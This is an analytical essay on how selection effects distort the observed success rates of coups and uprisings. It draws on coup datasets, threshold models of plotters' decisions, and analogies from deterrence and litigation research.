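# Selection effects in observed success rates of coups and uprisings

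## What a coup success rate measures and which cases it misses

A coup d'état is an attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the country's leader by illegal means. In 2011, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published a standard list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, and they have continued to update it. The list includes 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded.

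This success rate is remarkably high for a crime that can get everyone involved shot. But a discontented colonel who has yet to launch a coup would be wrong to conclude that his own chances are even. The 491 cases include only attempts that somebody chose to launch, that no government stopped beforehand, and that the press reported in enough detail for a researcher to check years later.

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt is overt if somebody has made a visible move to take power. Planning that has not reached that point is a plot (some datasets say "conspiracy"). An attempt succeeds if its perpetrators take power and hold it for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

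An uprising is a challenge from outside the state, such as a mass protest, a revolution or an armed rebellion. Student protests and riots in South Korea in 1960 led President Syngman Rhee to resign, but this isn't counted as a coup because nobody within his government tried to seize power. The 49.9% figure covers only coups, though the same kinds of distortion affect any success rate for uprisings.

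The observed success rate is the number of recorded successes divided by the number of recorded attempts. It can be used as a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases, taken as the starting estimate for a new case. Whether that is sensible depends on how cases get into the class.

### From grievance to dataset

The recent mutiny in Niger apparently began with a grievance about security. The junta that took power there in 2023 had promised to stabilise the country, but jihadist attacks on military positions increased. About a week before the mutiny, one such attack reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026).

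Grievances like this are common, and most don't lead to a coup attempt. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, compares leaders who gave their armies much the same provocation. Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried to abolish presidential term limits and lost office to a coup in 2009. Neighbouring Nicaragua abolished its own limits less than six months later and had no coup. Mamadou Tandja of Niger got rid of his term limit and was overthrown in 2010, while the leaders of Chad and Algeria, which had recently done the same, faced no coup. Powell argues that countries may share the motive but differ in how easily plotters can organise. So the first people to drop out are those with a motive but no means. They are probably the great majority, and no coup dataset records them.

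People with some means can start to plot, which largely consists of recruiting. Each recruit adds strength but might also talk. Rulers try to make this stage harder through coup-proofing, which covers measures that make coups more difficult or less attractive, such as rival armed units like a presidential guard, purges of officers whose loyalty is in doubt, and generous pay. Powell's examples include subsidised beer for the troops under Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia. A plotter who faces such measures and expects to lose will tend to wait. A plotter's threshold is the lowest chance of success at which he prefers acting to waiting, and it depends on what he stands to gain and lose. Plots that fall short of this threshold end quietly, and historians rarely hear of them.

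Governments break up other plots before the plotters act. In October 2000 the Haitian authorities arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot. Powell and Thyne exclude the episode because nobody had yet moved to take power and it is unclear whether anybody would have.

Soldiers in Niger rebelled around midnight on 28 August 2026. Shooting broke out near the presidential palace and at the main airport of the capital, Niamey, where the air force has a base. The rebels held the base for hours. They outnumbered the presidential guard but lost after Russia's Africa Corps, which has an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air. The government killed or arrested dozens of soldiers and paraded them on live television. The outcome reveals little about the rebels' odds. They may have had a fair chance because they outnumbered the guard,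 but the dataset will show only a failure.

Even then, the case has to get into the dataset. Powell and Thyne tentatively added it to their online data on the day it happened and promised to code the outcome within a week. But the ABC report, which came from the Associated Press, called the event a mutiny, whereas allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) described "an apparent attempt to seize power". The label matters because Powell and Thyne's definition excludes mutinies, in which soldiers revolt over their conditions without challenging the chief executive.

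Coders also sometimes reclassify events. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival registry at the University of Illinois, once listed an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022. The Cline Center has since reclassified it as a conspiracy, which removed one failure from the pool of attempts.

### Four chances that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 officers around the world want to rule their countries. Of these, 900 never act on it, and the other 100 each start a plot. Forty of the plotters give up, and the police break up 30 more plots. The remaining 30 plotters launch their coups, and 15 succeed. Of the 15 coups that fail, five are small, brief attempts in distant barracks that no newspaper reports. A researcher later finds 25 attempts, 15 of them successful.

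| Quantity | Value in the invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Success among recorded attempts | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Success among all plots | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| Chance facing the marginal plotter | Unknown; the counts do not settle it |
| Chance facing a randomly chosen officer who wants power | 15 of 1,000, or 1.5%, if this means how often such officers end up ruling |

The researcher can compute only the top row, and 49.9% is the real-world version of it.

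Limited data exist for the second row. The Cline Center counts known conspiracies as well as attempts, and in its data successful coups make up about 54% of launched attempts but 41% of all events when conspiracies are included. The true share among all plots is probably lower still, perhaps much lower, because no registry includes plots that were neither discovered nor carried out.

The marginal plotter's chance of success is exactly at the threshold, so acting and waiting look equally good. A success rate reflects the average chance among everyone who acts, not just marginal plotters, so a rate near one half doesn't show that plotters require even odds before they act. If some of those who act have a 90% chance and others only 30%, the average can be 50% even if no one required that. As long as plotters judge their chances correctly and share a threshold, the average for those who act can't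 be lower than that threshold, and it may be far higher.

Thresholds differ from person to person because waiting is safer for some than for others. Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his command. An officer in that position may reasonably accept odds that a secure rival would refuse. Something similar may have happened in Bolivia in June 2024, when General Juan José Zúñiga's troops tried to storm the presidential palace in La Paz a day after he lost his post as the country's top army commander. The attempt collapsed within hours. *Can Bolivia Ever Escape the Coup Trap?* (Chin and Wright 2024) describes the reason for the attempt as contested, so the case is suggestive at most.

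In the bottom row of the example table, 1.5% of ambitious officers end up in power. This share is low mainly because 900 of them never try, so it does not show how a particular officer would fare if he did. Counts of past events cannot show this either, because the people most like him never made an attempt. His chance of success is probably well below that of those who acted, since most people who want power command no troops and have no allies in the capital. The rarity of attempts is consistent with this. There have been 491 in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or roughly one for every 25. But rarity alone does not prove it, because people also refrain from coups out of loyalty or because they are content.

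### What pushes the rate up and what pushes it down

Three filters stand between the whole population of would-be plotters and the published figure.

Strategic selection is the distortion that arises because people act only when they think their chances are good enough. It raises the observed success rate above the chance facing a typical would-be plotter. Similarly, the survival rate of a surgeon who declines hopeless cases overstates the chances of the patients she turns away. The size of the distortion depends on how well plotters can judge their prospects. If they were guessing blindly, the attempts would be a fair sample of the plots.

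The detection filter removes plots from the record of attempts when the government stops them before launch. This always makes the observed success rate higher than the share of all plots that take power, because the foiled plots failed but are left out of the denominator. The effect is less clear when the observed rate is compared with how the plots would have done if they had all been launched. Careless conspirators are presumably easier to catch and would probably have bungled the coup as well, so catching them also raises the rate. But a large conspiracy backed by many regiments is hard to keep secret too. If the secret police mostly caught conspiracies of that sort, they would remove the strongest challengers, and the remaining attempts would succeed less often than the plots as a whole would have.

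The recording filter is the loss of real events, mostly small failures, either because no source reported them or because a dataset's rules exclude them. It raises the observed success rate because a new head of state is hard to miss, while a failed coup may last one night at a single garrison, and the government has good reason to play it down. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, which documents another of the main lists, Marshall and Marshall (2016) are confident that they have all the successful coups, less confident about failed attempts, and least confident about plots. If Powell and Thyne's sources had missed 50 failures and no successes, the true rate would be noticeably lower, at 45%.

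A dataset's definition of a coup can also exclude failed attempts. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win enough support in the military. A dataset that counts only attempts by soldiers would omit this one. Powell and Thyne chose a wider definition partly because a military-only one would bias the sample towards successes.

So far nearly everything inflates the figure. Two forces work the other way.

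Governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse to arrest people. Powell and Thyne quote the political scientist Harvey Kebschull on plots that were "deliberately contrived nonsense", and Marshall and Marshall put alleged plots in a separate category, noting that authorities often use them to justify repressing opposition leaders. Counting invented plots as failed attempts would make the success rate too low. This should have fairly little effect on the 49.9% figure, which counts only attempts that involved an overt move. It is more likely to affect rates that include plots, such as the Cline Center's 41%, since some of the conspiracies counted may be invented.

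The other is surrender. If the army's threat is credible enough, the ruler may give way before anyone attempts a coup. A coup would probably have worked in these cases, so leaving them out lowers the observed success rate. President Sourou-Migan Apithy of Benin resigned in November 1965 under pressure from parliament and finally from the military, and Marshall and Marshall list this as a resignation rather than a coup. In Argentina in 1959, military pressure forced out President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet but not Frondizi himself, and Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup either. Both episodes were at least partial victories for the officers.

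Mobutu Sese Seko, who had seized power in Zaire in 1965, gave way to his army high command in October 1966 by dismissing the prime minister it objected to, Colonel Leonard Mulamba. Nobody knows whether the generals would otherwise have moved against Mobutu, but he took the danger seriously. Powell describes how he then stopped building a professional army and began to coup-proof, placing obstacles to coordination within the forces and promoting officers largely by ethnicity. As a result, any later plotter faced worse odds than the generals had in 1966. Mobutu held power for more than 30 years, until the rebel leader Laurent-Désiré Kabila took the capital in May 1997. Because Kabila came from outside the state, his takeover does not count as a coup.

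## How choosing when to act changes the observed rate

A plotter who launches a coup trades what he has now for a gamble. Suppose that taking power is worth V to him, that a failed attempt costs him C, and that staying as he is has a value of s. If his chance of success is p, the gamble is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average, so he does better to act when

pV − (1 − p)C > s

Solving for p gives his threshold, p∗:

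p∗ = (s + C) / (V + C)

If V and C are both 100, a plotter whose present position is worth nothing to him (s = 0) needs a 50% chance of success. A general with a comfortable post worth 40 needs 70%, because he gives up the post by acting. For an officer who expects the president to arrest him next week, s is negative. If it is −60, his threshold is 20%. At −100, waiting is as bad as failing, so he will act on any chance of success. Idi Amin's position in 1971 was probably closer to this officer's than to the general's.

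In terms of odds, the same rule is that a plotter acts when p/(1 − p) is greater than (s + C)/(V − s), which is what he stands to lose divided by what he stands to gain, both relative to waiting. His threshold probability is therefore one half only if the potential loss and gain are equal. The value of waiting, s, includes any better opportunity he expects later, so a colonel who thinks the president will be abroad next month should require a higher chance of success to act today.

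A plotter's threshold, the lowest chance of success at which he will act, depends on the value of the prize as well as the punishment for failure. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011) sets out a similar rule in which failure is worth zero, so the threshold is the value of the status quo divided by the value of the prize. In its model, a successful plotter can try to keep power, or he can call an election and accept the policies that voters choose. Suppose that the status quo is worth 0.2 to him, and that keeping power is worth 1 but has an 80% chance of working. The prize is then worth 0.8, and his threshold is 25%. If pressure from foreign donors cuts his chance of keeping power to 30%, and an election is worth 0.4 to him, he will call the election. This halves the value of the prize and so doubles his threshold to 50%.

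Something like this may have happened after the Cold War. Goemans and Marinov find that before 1990 most successful coups put their leaders durably in power, while 74% of later ones led to competitive elections within five years. They suggest that coups became rarer partly because plotters had less to gain. If so, the attempts that still went ahead should have had better odds of success than the ones plotters dropped.

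### Three populations with the same success rate

In a simple model, groups have many opportunities to launch a coup, each with its own chance of success. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how a quantity between 0 and 1, such as this chance, varies across cases. Under Beta(1, 9), the average chance is 10%, with most opportunities close to hopeless and a few good ones. For any Beta(1, b), the share of opportunities with a chance above a threshold t is (1 − t)^b, and their average chance is 1 − (1 − t) × b/(b + 1).

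If b is 9 and everyone has a threshold of 40%, plotters act on 0.6^9 of their opportunities, or about 1%. They succeed in 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 of those attempts, or 46%. But quite different populations give the same success rate.

| Population of opportunities | Average chance | Threshold | Opportunities taken | Attempts that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 40% | 1% | 46% |
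| Beta(1, 4) | 20% | 32.5% | 21% | 46% |
| Any population with an average of 46% | 46% | None; everyone acts | 100% | 46% |

A researcher who knows only that 46% of attempts succeeded cannot tell these worlds apart, even though an attempt at a randomly chosen opportunity is more than four times as likely to succeed in the third as in the first.

The success rate also depends surprisingly little on how hard coups are. With the threshold held at 40%, lowering the average chance of success from 20% to 10% and then to 5% reduces the success rate from 52% to 46% and then to 43%. The share of opportunities taken falls from 13% to 1% and then to 0.006%, a factor of about 2,000. So a ruler who makes coups much harder mainly reduces how often people try, with little effect on how often attempts succeed. This result depends on a distribution in which good opportunities are much rarer than bad ones,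 which seems a reasonable guess for coups.

### Why the average attempt beats the marginal one

In the first row of the table, the marginal plotter has a 40% chance of success and the average attempt has a 46% chance. In the second row, the gap is more than twice as large, 32.5% against 46%. The average is higher because it includes all the plotters who were well above the threshold.

Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, which they know best from research on discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed testing lenders for bias by comparing repayment rates. If Black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the bank is presumably holding them to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches to show how this test can go wrong. Suppose that white drivers have either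 a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and that Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, even though they apply the same standard to both.

A higher coup success rate doesn't necessarily mean that plotters are more cautious. If 75% of attempts succeed in one country and 50% in another, plotters in the first may be equally willing to take risks but have better opportunities.

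Knowing how many opportunities plotters pass up would help, but it isn't enough to determine the lowest chance of success they will accept. Simoiu and colleagues show the same problem in police searches with two hypothetical worlds in which each group of drivers has the same search rate and the same rate of contraband finds. The search threshold for one group is 35% in one world and 25% in the other, which reverses the direction of the discrimination. For coups, suppose that 99% of opportunities have a 2% chance of success and the other 1% have a 46% chance. If plotters take only the better opportunities, they act on 1% of them and succeed 46% of the time, which matches the first row of the table. But their threshold could be anywhere from just above 2% to 46%, because no opportunities fall between those two values.

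Comparisons can still be informative. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proves that, under one condition, a group with both a lower rate of favourable decisions and a higher success rate must face a higher threshold. The group's share of cases must either always rise or always fall as the chance of success increases. This condition can fail when chances are more spread out in one group than in the other. In one of the paper's examples, a bank requires at least a 50% chance of repayment from everybody, but one group gets fewer loans (38% of applicants against 50%) and repays more of them (67% against 62%).

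Comparing coups before and after the end of the Cold War could help show whether plotters became choosier. If attempts had become rarer and more successful, this would be decent evidence that they had, provided that the condition held and the number of opportunities had not itself collapsed. But *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) reports that the success rate "barely moves as attempt rates collapse", so the comparison does not provide this evidence. The same pattern would appear in moving from the second row of the table to the first, where the threshold rises but opportunities also get worse.

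Capozza offers a bolder explanation for why the observed success rate is near one half. On this account, plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the rate reflects their ratio of risk to reward and reveals little about the regimes they attack.

If a group's chances of success rise smoothly and it acts as soon as they first reach its threshold, every attempt is made at the threshold, and the gap between the average success rate and the threshold disappears. Simoiu and colleagues describe a similar result in policing. In a model by Knowles and co-authors, drivers and officers respond to each other until the success rate of searches equals the search threshold. Critics replied that this requires drivers to know exactly how likely the police are to search them.

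The assumption that the chance of success changes smoothly is a strong one for coups too. A riot or the president's departure for a summit can turn a hopeless plot into a promising one overnight. Groups whose chances jump like this will act when their chances are already above their threshold, so their success rate will be higher than the threshold. Capozza's explanation also requires the typical plotter to have about as much to gain as to lose, since only then is the threshold one half. That might be true, but nobody can measure how much a colonel values becoming president or fears being executed. The near-even success rate is therefore consistent with the explanation but only weak evidence for it.

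### Plotters who overrate their chances

All of this assumes that plotters know their chances. If they misjudge them, the attempts they launch will disproportionately include cases where they overestimated their chances.

Suppose there are 1,000 plots, of which 900 have a 20% chance of success and 100 have a 60% chance. Plotters act only if they think their chance is at least 50%, but 10% of each group mistake their chance for that of the other group. Then 90 of the stronger plots go ahead, along with 90 of the weaker ones by mistake. Of these 180 attempts, 54 + 18 = 72 succeed, which is 40%.

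Everyone who acts believes he has a 60% chance and would refuse anything under 50%, but the attempts succeed only 40% of the time. Plotters who overrate their chances are behind 9% of the plots but half of the attempts. The ten strong plotters who underrate their chances never act, so their errors don't offset the overconfident ones in the observed success rate. That rate would be 60% if every plotter judged his chances correctly, and 24%, the average for all the plots, if plotters were right only half the time.

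A sufficiently careful plotter would avoid this shortfall. He would know that weak plots are common, and that a plot that looks strong is as likely as not to be weak. His real chance of success is therefore 40%, so he should wait. If all plotters made this correction, their attempts would succeed at least as often as their threshold requires. The shortfall occurs because plotters trust a first impression without allowing for how common weak plots are. Secrecy probably makes this mistake harder to avoid, because a plotter can't ask many people for a second opinion.

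Errors therefore work against inframarginality. If plotters make them, the average threshold of those who acted could be higher than the observed 49.9%.

### When the ruler responds

A ruler can raise s by paying officers well or giving in to their demands, and lower it by threatening them.

In the same Beta(1, 4) population, with V and C at 100 and s at zero, plotters need at least a 50% chance of success to act. They act on about 6% of their opportunities, and 60% of attempts succeed. If the ruler raises officers' pay until s is 40, the threshold rises to 70%. Plotters then act on under 1% of their opportunities, and 76% of attempts succeed. If instead every officer fears a purge and s is −60, plotters act on 41% of their opportunities, and 36% of attempts succeed. Higher pay therefore makes coups rarer but more likely to succeed, while fear of a purge has the opposite effect. This calculation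 leaves out the plots that a purge destroys.

If the ruler values his office as much as the plotter does and knows the plotter's chance of success, there is always a payment that suits both. The ruler expects to lose pV from a coup attempt, where p is the chance of success and V is the value of the office. The plotter expects to gain only pV − (1 − p)C, where C is his loss if the attempt fails, and will accept that much to stay at home. So a coup should happen only if something prevents the deal. The ruler may not know about the plot, may underestimate it, or may be short of money, or the plotter may not trust him to keep paying.

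Pitchik (2003) models a ruler's shortage of the money or other means needed to avert a coup. The threat of a coup constrains a dictator's policy towards a group of "kingmakers", and coups happen when a shock is bad enough to make averting one too costly. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* reports that a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by 47 percent on average, which fits this model. But a recession might also improve the plotters' chances by turning the public against the government, so the figure doesn't show that rulers ran out of bribes.

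Misjudgement is harder to study. In a related argument about international conflict, *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) concludes that researchers may get quite good at anticipating crises but will probably predict which ones become wars little better than chance. If two sides bargain over everything they can both see, a fight must be caused by something that at least one of them couldn't see, and an outside researcher is unlikely to see it either.

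Concessions to the strongest challengers lower the observed success rate, but perhaps only slightly. If the ruler in the second row of the table recognises every opportunity with a chance of success above 70% and concedes, the success rate of the remaining attempts falls only from 46% to 45%, because such strong opportunities are rare in that population. The drop would be larger in a country where the army could usually take power if it wanted to.

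### Fearon on threats that fail

Researchers who study military threats have long argued about much the same problem. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state stepped in to defend the target. They judged that the defender's threat worked in 34 of them, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed many of the same crises, accepted only ten as real tests, and found at most two successes.

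Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that both sides of the deterrence debate overlooked how states get into crises. General deterrence means discouraging anyone from making a challenge, and immediate deterrence means making an existing challenger back down. A state that looks ready to fight deters half-hearted challengers. Those who challenge it anyway are probably determined, expect resistance, and won't back down when they meet it. A state that looks weak attracts opportunists, who may retreat at the first sign of trouble. More credible threats will therefore fail more often in a list of crises, even though credibility helps prevent crises and, all else equal, would help in any given crisis. By excluding cases with unconvincing threats, Lebow and Stein kept the cases where threats were most likely to fail.

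Fearon compares two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting the United States to stay out. When Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that he would have gone to war. In 1914 the German chancellor seems to have thought Russian intervention about as likely as not when he backed Austria against Serbia. Russia's mobilisation was a far more believable threat than Roosevelt's fleet, but Germany did not back down. These cases illustrate the argument well, but the evidence is weaker than the logic because Fearon chose them for that purpose and Lebow and Stein's ten cases are too few to prove much.

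Fearon expects the same problem wherever people's choices create the cases, and mentions revolutions as an example. It applies fairly directly to coups. Suppose two countries have the same Beta(1, 4) opportunities and s is zero in both, but one punishes failed plotters three times as harshly, so that C is 300 instead of 100. The harsher country's threshold is 75% instead of 50%, and 80% of its attempts succeed instead of 60%. Harsh punishment deters all but the best-placed plotters and makes things worse for any who fail, but someone who looked only at attempts might conclude that it helps coups.

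A presidential guard directly lowers every plotter's chance of success, which on its own would reduce the observed success rate a little. But rulers who face dangerous armies have the most reason to build one. Success rates in a list of attempts could therefore be almost the same with and without guards, even if guards had prevented dozens of coups.

In Fearon's view, the decision to challenge and the decision to back down belong to one process, so a theory has to cover both. He does not think researchers can treat selection as a mere flaw in the sample and correct for it. A theory of coups therefore has to explain attempts and outcomes together.

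### The fifty-percent argument from the courts

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard, because the parties settle the clear ones. A similar selection effect might explain why about half of coup attempts succeed.

In their model, each dispute falls on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond a fixed point. Both parties know where that point is, but each slightly misjudges where the case falls. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by enough. The required gap is the two parties' combined extra cost of a trial over a settlement, divided by the damages. If damages are $100,000 and a trial costs the parties $30,000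 more in total than settling, their estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

Disagreements large enough to lead to trial mostly occur in close cases. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff places the case exactly at the deciding point and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff then sees a 50% chance of a plaintiff win and the defendant sees a 16% chance. They disagree by 34 points, so they go to court. If both place the case two standard deviations lower, their estimates fall to 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. As the parties get better at judging cases, only disputes very near the deciding point reach trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them.

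*The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) eventually proved that the win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' errors approach zero, if the parties have equal stakes and always settle when a settlement would suit both. It also showed that when those errors are not close to zero, selection does not always bring the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial.

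Under other assumptions, trials can have any win rate, as in the simple and common model of litigation used in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996). Whatever that rate is, the settled cases could have had any other rate if they had gone to trial. Gelbach (2016) discusses Shavell's suggestion that the pull towards 50% came from special assumptions about how symmetrical and accurate the parties' beliefs are.

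The evidence from real courts is mixed. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies find win rates other than 50%, though unequal stakes could explain some of this. But Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found the expected pattern across case types and judges, with win rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial and widely varying rates where many did. Chang and Hubbard (2021) also found strongly suggestive evidence for the model in about half a million observations from Taiwan.

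Priest and Klein's more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. Klerman and Lee describe a test from thirteenth-century England, where judges stopped honouring private settlements of criminal prosecutions and sent the settled cases to juries. The rates of guilt in the settled and litigated cases differed by more than a factor of two. No one can run this test on coups because it would require carrying out abandoned plots.

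The fifty-percent argument about trials mostly does not transfer to coups, because a trial requires both sides to turn down a deal, whereas a coup requires only one side to act. A defendant who is sure to lose will usually settle, which keeps the plaintiff's strongest cases out of court. But a ruler often doesn't know about a plot that is sure to succeed. The plotter can't safely bargain with him, because revealing the plot might lead to arrest and no court would enforce the ruler's promises. A colonel with a 90% chance of success will therefore generally attempt the coup. Since plotters abandon weak attempts and go ahead with strong ones, the observed success rate can be anywhere from their threshold for acting upwards.

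*Narrower Door to Approach the 50%* distinguishes lawsuits that reach court because of estimation errors from those that reach court because of their costs and benefits. The threshold rule for coups is based on costs and benefits, so it does not particularly select for close contests.

The argument is more likely to hold in open standoffs, such as those in Argentina in 1959 and Zaire in 1966, when the army made demands and the ruler could judge the threat. Strong challenges can then end in concessions and weak ones can be dropped, so neither becomes a coup attempt. Removing both groups leaves an average success rate somewhere between the two cut-offs, which needn't be one half. To get one half, Priest and Klein also need equal stakes and very accurate judgement by both sides. They thought that about 99% of American legal cases settled, but Klerman and Lee put the figure at around two-thirds,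 which implies that litigants make much larger errors. Plotters working in secret are unlikely to judge their chances more accurately than lawyers who have exchanged documents.

Success rates in individual countries are not all near one half. In Powell and Thyne's list, 9 of 13 coup attempts in Haiti succeeded, while all 13 in Venezuela failed. Rates based on so few attempts vary a lot by chance, and these are two of the more extreme cases. But if every attempt had even odds, the chance of all 13 in a given set failing would be only about 1 in 8,000.

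## What coup datasets count and leave out

The tallies for Haiti and Venezuela come from Powell and Thyne's list, and other researchers might well arrive at different numbers for both countries. Scholars disagree about who can carry out a coup, how far a plot has to go to count as an attempt, and how long the plotters must hold power to have succeeded, and each of these choices can change the success rate.

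### Four lists and their rules

Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because major news outlets often miss them and partly because governments sometimes invent them. They concede that their seven-day test of success is somewhat arbitrary. The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane counted a coup as successful if the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing. Powell and Thyne rejected this test because a coder would have to know what the conspirators wanted. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for example, oversaw elections and banned members of the military from standing.

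The seven-day threshold for success is a low bar for someone deciding whether to risk his life. Lieutenant Colonel Damiba, who took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022, counts as a success even though another coup removed him about eight months later.

Marshall and Marshall, who compile their list for the Center for Systemic Peace, count a coup as successful only if those who seize power keep it for at least a month. A coup whose leader rules for two weeks is a success on Powell and Thyne's list but a failure on theirs. Marshall and Marshall also leave out countries that never reached a population of 500,000, such as São Tomé and Príncipe. Unlike Powell and Thyne, they record plots, and they separate plots that officials reported thwarting from those that officials only alleged, which usually involved less formal legal proceedings. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coups d'Etat 1946-2021*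 keeps the same categories.

Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced a third list, Colpus, in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*. They distinguish coups that replace the leader but preserve the ruling coalition from coups that change the coalition substantially. They find that poverty, which researchers have long linked to coups, predicts only the second kind. A general who replaces another general presumably needs fewer people to switch sides than one who overthrows a whole regime, so a single success rate for all coups may average two kinds of attempt with rather different chances of success.

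The Cline Center has the broadest definition. It counts attempts by rebels as well as soldiers to overthrow one or more branches of a national government. It also counts auto-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution does not allow. It classes the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup". Every event needs at least two sources, a sensible precaution that probably excludes some small failed attempts.

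### From 1,259 candidates to 457 coups

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and got 2,141 potential coups between 1950 and 2006. Many entries lacked a month or a day, and after these were matched to dated entries, 1,259 candidates remained. For 377 of them, at least two of the earlier datasets agreed on the exact date and the outcome, which made them easy to verify. Powell and Thyne kept only 73 of the other 882. A final search of the news up to 2010 added seven, for a total of 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

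They give the number of rejected candidates as 811 in one place and 809 in another. The reasons were as follows.

| Reason for rejection | Candidates |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 |
| No overt attempt to seize power | 167 |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 |
| Too little detail to match it to a known event | 89 |
| Seizure of extra power by the leader himself | 52 |
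| Challenge to somebody other than the leader | 46 |
| Legal attempt to remove the leader | 45 |
| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt without a wider bid for power | 25 |
| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 18 |

(The article's text prints 139 for the events with too little detail, but its percentages and its total fit 89.)

Most of the cases that Powell and Thyne dropped from earlier lists reflected different definitions of a coup rather than mistakes by earlier researchers. When Salvadoran guerrillas launched their first major offensive in 1981, they urged soldiers to defect, and some lists included this as a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne dropped it because nobody in the government helped the guerrillas. They also dropped a case from December 1964, when South Vietnam's military leaders dissolved the legislature and arrested politicians, because the president stayed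 in place. Other cases were very vague. One dataset has a successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 with no month or day, while others have coups there on three different dates that year.

Powell and Thyne do not break the rejected events down by outcome, so the effect on the success rate is hard to estimate. The 167 candidates without an overt attempt were mostly plots and rumours, which by definition did not take power, so dropping them raised the rate. Dropping cases of leaders seizing extra power probably lowered it, since a president who already commands the army and the police has a large advantage.

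The 171 events without evidence matter most, because some of them were probably real. Powell and Thyne think a handful were data-entry errors, such as the wrong country or year. Others may have come from foreign-language sources or personal knowledge that they could not check. Edward Luttwak, who compiled one of the 14 datasets, had extensive experience in foreign policy, and Powell and Thyne found no evidence for about a quarter of the events they rejected from his list. The missing coups are much less likely to be successes than failures. If all 171 events were real attempts that failed, the success rate would drop from 49.7% to 36%. If half were, it would drop to 42%.

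### How a definition can select for success

A dataset that counts only coups with military perpetrators leaves out failed civilian attempts like Mamadou Dia's in Senegal, but it keeps most of the coups in which civilians succeed. Civilian politicians often start a coup alone, and the army decides later whether to back them. If it does, soldiers usually become perpetrators too, and the dataset counts the coup.

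Suppose soldiers start 100 coups and succeed in 50, while civilian politicians start another 100. The army joins 40 of the civilian attempts, which all succeed, and the other 60 fail. The true success rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%. A list that includes only attempts involving the military omits the 60 failed civilian attempts, so its success rate is 90 out of 140, or 64%.

More inclusive lists have a similar problem. The Cline Center's data up to 2023 include 443 successful coups and 352 failed attempts, compared with 245 and 246 in Powell and Thyne's list. The Cline Center's list starts five years earlier, but that can't account for most of the gap. About two-thirds of the extra cases are successes, though one might expect a more inclusive list to add mainly obscure failures.

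Auto-coups probably explain part of this. Another possible reason is that an uprising or rebellion looks more like a coup once it has won. The Cline Center has an entry for Serbia in 2000, when mass protests brought down Slobodan Milošević. Researchers are less likely to list a protest movement that faded away as a failed coup. A dataset that includes successful movements but leaves most of the failed ones to other datasets will have too high a success rate. Powell and Thyne avoid much of this problem by requiring perpetrators from inside the state, though the boundary between coups and other conflicts is blurry for everyone. In a leading dataset of armed conflicts, they found 38 events that they think are really coups.

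### What Powell and Thyne's bias tests can detect

Powell and Thyne worried that they had missed coups in places with few Western reporters. The *New York Times* supplies 77% of the sources they list, partly because other researchers can easily consult it. To check for bias, they examined the 171 candidate events they could not verify. If their news sources covered some region or decade poorly, a larger share of its candidates should have been unverifiable.

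The share was highest in the regions that Western media cover least, but the differences between regions were not statistically significant (p = 0.37, meaning that if there were no real differences, chance would produce ones at least this large about 37% of the time). The share also showed no significant trend over time, and the 1950s had fewer unverifiable events than any decade except the 2000s.

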